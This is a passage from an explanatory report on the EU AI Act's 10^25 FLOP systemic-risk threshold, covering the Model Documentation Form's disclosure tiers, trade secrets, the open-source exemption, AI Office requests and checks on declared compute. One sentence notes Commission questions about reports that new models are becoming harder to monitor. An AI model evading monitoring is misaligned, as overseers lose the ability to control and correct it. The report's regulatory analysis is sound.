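France and Germany want a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The French company Mistral would benefit from a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which would exclude both Mistral Large and Mistral Large 2. Epoch AI estimates their training compute at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was among the experts who supported revising the number and adding a way for providers to rebut the presumption. The Act already lets providers contest their classification, so the experts presumably wanted an easier or more formal route.

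In July 2025 the Commission planned to brief member states on an update to the threshold at the European AI Board's meeting on 18 September. It preferred to handle the update separately from its wider simplification of digital law, which was possible because it can change the threshold through a delegated act.

Two summaries of an internal Commission note from February 2026 seem at first to conflict. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission gave low priority to the criteria for designating a model as having systemic risk. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), which summarizes the same MLex reporting, lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities.

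The two accounts probably describe different pieces of legislation. Article 51 allows the Commission to change the threshold, while Article 52 allows it to amend the designation criteria in Annex XIII. LexisNexis lists those criteria separately, as a low priority, which agrees with Bertuzzi. The Commission most likely meant to review the threshold in 2026 and leave the criteria for later, but this is an inference because the note is not public.

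The Commission can review the threshold without changing it. As of 9 April 2026, it had not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, although experts and governments had urged it to act and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The amendments to the Act that took effect in July did not change the threshold, and *Beyond Training* still gave it as 10^25 FLOP in September. Uuk's account of the AI Board's 18 November meeting mentions a review of technological developments but no proposal to move the threshold.

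## What goes in the documentation, and who may see the compute figure

Annex XI of the AI Act, which lists what the technical documentation must contain, gives FLOP only as an example of how to record training compute. It doesn't fix a unit or a level of precision, so a provider that recorded only chip-hours could argue that it had complied. The Code of Practice is much more specific and also distinguishes between what different readers may see.

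### The Model Documentation Form

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out what a signatory must have on file when it places a model on the market. Its transparency chapter, written by a working group that Oliver and Bommasani led, includes a template called the *Model Documentation Form*. A signatory can fill in the Form or record the same information in another way. It must update the record when the model changes and keep the old versions for ten years after the model went on the market.

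The Form marks each item for one or more of three recipients: the AI Office, the member states' AI regulators, and downstream providers (the companies that build AI systems on the model). Several items have a precise version for the AI Office and a rough one for other recipients.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP, to at least two significant figures | Order of magnitude only | Nothing |
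| How the provider measured compute | Description | Same description | Nothing |
| Training time | Calendar days, and chip-days for each type of chip, to at least one significant figure | One of four ranges, from under a month to over six months | Nothing |
| Energy used for training | Megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures | Same figure | Nothing |
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | One of eight ranges | Same range |
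| Amount of training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Nothing |

The model in the worked example has a cumulative training compute of 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP. On the compute line, the company would enter at least 1.1 × 10^25 for the AI Office and 10^25 for national authorities. Downstream providers would get no figure. The company should state in its description of the method that the total includes 10^24 FLOP for generating private synthetic data. Without that stage, the total is 9.6 × 10^24, so a reader who didn't know which count the company had used could misjudge whether the model meets the threshold.

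The rough version is ambiguous near the threshold, where it matters most. The Form doesn't define "order of magnitude", which could mean rounding down to a power of ten or rounding to the nearest one. A model trained with 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP would be reported as 10^24 by the first method and 10^25 by the second, so a national official who reads 10^25 can't be sure that the model passed the threshold.

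On the other hand, the official may be able to work out a better figure from the reported energy use, which national authorities get at full precision. Suppose the company's 8,000 H100 chips ran for 39 days and drew 1.2 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling. That is about 9,000 megawatt-hours. An official who guessed the chip, the power draw and a utilisation of 40% could work backwards to roughly 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Guessing an older chip, such as Nvidia's A100, would about halve the result, but even this crude estimate is more informative than an order of magnitude.

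A provider that rents its chips can enter "N/A" for energy consumption if it can't estimate the figure because the hardware company withholds critical information. There is also no common method for measuring energy consumption, so for now each provider has to describe its own. Bertuzzi reported in February 2026 that the Commission had made a common method a low priority for the year.

These tiers exist only in the Code. A provider that hasn't signed it must still document its compute under Annex XI, but hasn't committed to the Form's level of precision.

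### Requests and trade secrets

Downstream providers receive their part of the documentation without asking the AI Office. Regulators receive their part only on request, and national authorities must make that request through the AI Office.

According to the Form, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and cover only items "strictly necessary" for the task. A national authority's task is typically to check a high-risk AI system that one company has built on another company's model. For example, a regulator investigating whether a recruitment tool discriminates against older applicants would have good reason to ask about biases in the training data, but would probably not need the number of operations used to train the model. National authorities may therefore rarely see compute figures, even rounded ones.

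The AI Office can more easily justify seeing the compute figure, since compute determines which rules apply to a model. For models above 10^25 FLOP, it should already have an estimate from the provider's notification.

Under Article 53(7), the confidentiality rules of Article 78 cover everything that authorities obtain under Article 53, including trade secrets. EU law defines a trade secret as information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A compute figure could well qualify unless the company has published it in a research paper.

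Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect intellectual property and confidential business information. They must ask only for data they strictly need, keep it secure, and delete it when they no longer need it. Authorities can still exchange information with one another and issue warnings, and the article doesn't override duties to provide information under member states' criminal law.

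A journalist or researcher could also request a provider's notification under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access to documents. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest. A provider would presumably object, and the requester would have to explain why the public needs the compute figure.

Downstream providers may be able to obtain the compute figure by requesting it. Under the Code, they can ask for additional information that they need to comply with their own obligations, and the signatory should normally answer within 14 days. A company that plans to retrain a model heavily could argue that its request qualifies, because it needs the original compute figure to apply the one-third rule. But the signatory can still invoke trade secrets, and the Form's blank compute column for downstream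 providers suggests that many would.

### The open-source exemption

Article 53(2) exempts a provider from keeping the record if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the parameters, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, or if it restricts companies with a large number of users. The provider also can't charge for the model.

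An exempt provider still has to adopt a copyright policy and publish the training-content summary. It doesn't have to record its training compute, supply that figure to the AI Office under Article 53, or prepare documentation for downstream companies.

The exemption is based on the idea that openness makes much of the paperwork unnecessary, which is only partly true of compute. Anyone can download an open model and count its parameters, but they can't tell from the download how many tokens it was trained on, and the exemption doesn't depend on publishing that number. A dense model with 70 billion parameters would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP to train on one trillion tokens and about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion.

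The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk. An open-source provider whose project might come near 10^25 FLOP therefore still has to estimate its compute, if only to know whether it is exempt.

### What the public can find out

Three kinds of publication might help an outsider estimate a model's compute, and none of them has to include the figure.

The Commission's template for the training-content summary includes the amount of training text, but only in three bands: under one billion tokens, one billion to ten trillion (a 10,000-fold range), and over ten trillion.

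Signatories of the Code's chapter on safety and security also publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summaries describe their safeguards and the results of their risk assessments in general terms, and companies can remove sensitive commercial information. A company may include its training compute, but the Code doesn't require it to.

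Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while respecting trade secrets. The Commission doesn't appear to have published one. As of October 2026, the European Commission's *Article 52*, its online copy of the provision, linked to the guidelines but not to any list. The resources at the end of the European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) didn't include a list either. The Commission could have published one elsewhere, but I would expect to find it in one of these two places.

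Even a complete list of models with systemic risk would reveal little about their compute. Listing would suggest that a model had passed 10^25 FLOP, but the Commission can also designate smaller models, and Article 52(6) doesn't require it to say why a model is listed. A model's absence would be harder to interpret, because the model could be below the threshold, or its provider could have successfully contested the classification or failed to notify the Commission.

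For the model in the worked example, an outsider would see from the summary that the training data exceeded ten trillion tokens of text. If the company keeps the parameter count secret, the token count alone gives no useful minimum or maximum for the compute. If the outsider learns that the model is dense and has 100 billion parameters, the formula 6PD gives a minimum of 6 × 10^24 FLOP. There is still no maximum, because the top band has no upper limit, so the outsider can't tell whether the model passes the threshold unless it is on the list.

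A downstream provider can estimate compute only slightly more precisely. Suppose the documentation it receives gives another model's size as 100 to 500 billion parameters, and the public summary gives the amount of text as one billion to ten trillion tokens. If the model is dense, its training compute was between 6 × 10^20 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the upper bound is 50,000 times the lower. The range is even wider for a mixture-of-experts model, because the Form records the total number of parameters, not the number used for each token.

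People outside the AI Office learn about compute mainly from what developers choose to publish and from independent estimates. The mandatory summaries cover training data, and even on that subject they have been disappointing. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, from August 2026, reports that many developers had given only cursory information about their training data, or none.

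### The first requests for information

The AI Office can demand much more information than it publishes. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, says the Office's supervision was very cooperative before it sent its first formal requests in August 2026. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler thinks they were less simple than the title suggests. By then, the Office expected providers to have checked whether the rules on general-purpose models and systemic risk applied to them, and to have drafted their documentation.

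Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but she did not name them. The Commission asked how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, but Virkkunen did not mention compute.

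A company that doesn't answer gets a second request, and can be fined if it ignores that too. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. According to Uuk, it asked about the number of recent safety incidents, their effects in the EU, the companies' changes to their safety practices, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The known requests have mostly followed the year's security incidents and the copyright dispute. The Office may also have asked for compute figures, but nobody has reported it.

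Staffing limits how much the AI Office can follow up. A few days after Stan reported 36 people in the evaluation unit, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report from September that the AI safety unit had only about 40. These figures may cover much the same group, so adding them together could count people twice.

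The Office can also draw on an outside scientific panel of 60 members. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying AI-enabled systems, became the Office's lead scientific adviser. Even so, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained in the autumn that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like.

### How to check a declared figure

The AI Office can use the full documentation to check whether a provider's figures are consistent. In the worked example, the company would report at least 3 × 10^5 H100 chip-days. At the chip's 16-bit peak speed, that is enough for about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so a declared total of 1.1 × 10^25 implies a utilisation of about 43%, which is plausible. If the company had declared 3 × 10^24, the implied utilisation would be 12%, and the Office would have good reason to ask how the chips were used.

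But the test is too coarse to settle close cases. A declared figure of 9.6 × 10^24 implies 37% utilisation, which is just as believable.

The Office could also estimate the compute from the parameters and tokens. The company trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens, so 6PD gives 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. This is 10^24 FLOP less than the company's total because it omits the compute used to generate synthetic data. On the Form, providers describe how they generated such data but not how much they generated, and the size of the training set excludes tokens they discarded. If the company had wrongly left the compute for synthetic data out of its total, the total would match the estimate. To find the error, the Office would have to notice that the company had used private synthetic data and ask how much compute went into generating it.

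These tests only check a provider's statements against each other, so a company that understated its chip-days and its compute in the same proportion would pass.

Independent evidence is harder to obtain. Cloud invoices, electricity bills and training logs would help, but information requests under Article 91 of the Act go to the model's provider, not to the company that rents out the chips. The Office can evaluate the model, but test results indicate compute only roughly, as Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores show. McNeil notes that the Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation.

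Employees may be the best source, since they can know about a training run that the company has left out of its documents. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with providers to report violations, and another for downstream companies that suspect a model's provider of breaking the rules.

The November 2026 open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, also supported it, as did researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories want the EU to check evaluation results too, and the Commission to follow its information requests with stronger measures where necessary, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They argue that this would benefit European companies.

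None of this would require anyone to publish a compute figure, because an authority can verify it in confidence, as a tax office checks a company's accounts.

### Should the figure be public?

OpenAI made the best-known argument for secrecy in its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The company withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and training methods, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

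The competitive argument has some force because rivals can combine a compute figure with other information about a model. If they know a dense model's parameters and training compute, they can divide compute by parameters to estimate how many tokens the developer used. If the model performs unusually well for its compute, they also learn that a better method exists. However, a rounded figure would reveal much less, and competitors can already estimate compute roughly from a model's performance.

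The safety argument is weaker for the compute figure alone. Nobody could build a model just from knowing that it took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The figure does indicate how large an effort was needed, which might encourage a well-funded imitator, but the imitator could get a similar idea from published estimates.

Some developers have willingly published the number. Meta reported in its 2024 paper on Llama 3 that the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, was pre-trained on 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A year later Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He was objecting to the Code as a whole, and Meta had already disclosed more about compute than the public would have learned from the Form. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It complained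 that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and went too far on copyright, but it did not single out compute either.

Supporters of disclosure include researchers at the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-based project that scores developers on what they publish, including training compute. They regard transparency as a condition for holding companies accountable. Bommasani, a leader of the project, also co-wrote the Code's transparency chapter with Oliver. The chapter goes less far and only encourages signatories to consider making the documented information public, "in whole or in part".

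If the compute figure were public, outside researchers could compare it with a company's known hardware, its research papers and its competitors' models, and tell the AI Office when something looked wrong. They could also find omissions. At present, if a provider fails to notify the Office, an outsider usually has only an estimate as evidence. One argument against disclosure is that the Office already has the right to the figure and can check it against confidential records, but this would be more persuasive if the Office had the staff to check every model.

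Publishing the order of magnitude would be an obvious compromise, as the Form already includes it for national authorities. If the Commission defined it as the compute rounded down to a power of ten, a figure of 10^25 would show that a model had reached the threshold, but rivals would learn the compute only to within a factor of ten. It would also help some companies that modify other people's models, although they would need the exact figure to apply the one-third rule precisely. If a company knows only that the original model took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, the safe limit for its own training is a third of the lower number, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is the same as the Commission's fallback for a model with systemic risk, so the published figure would not help a company modifying a model in this range. For an original model between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, the limit would rise from the fallback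 of 3.3 × 10^22 to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP.
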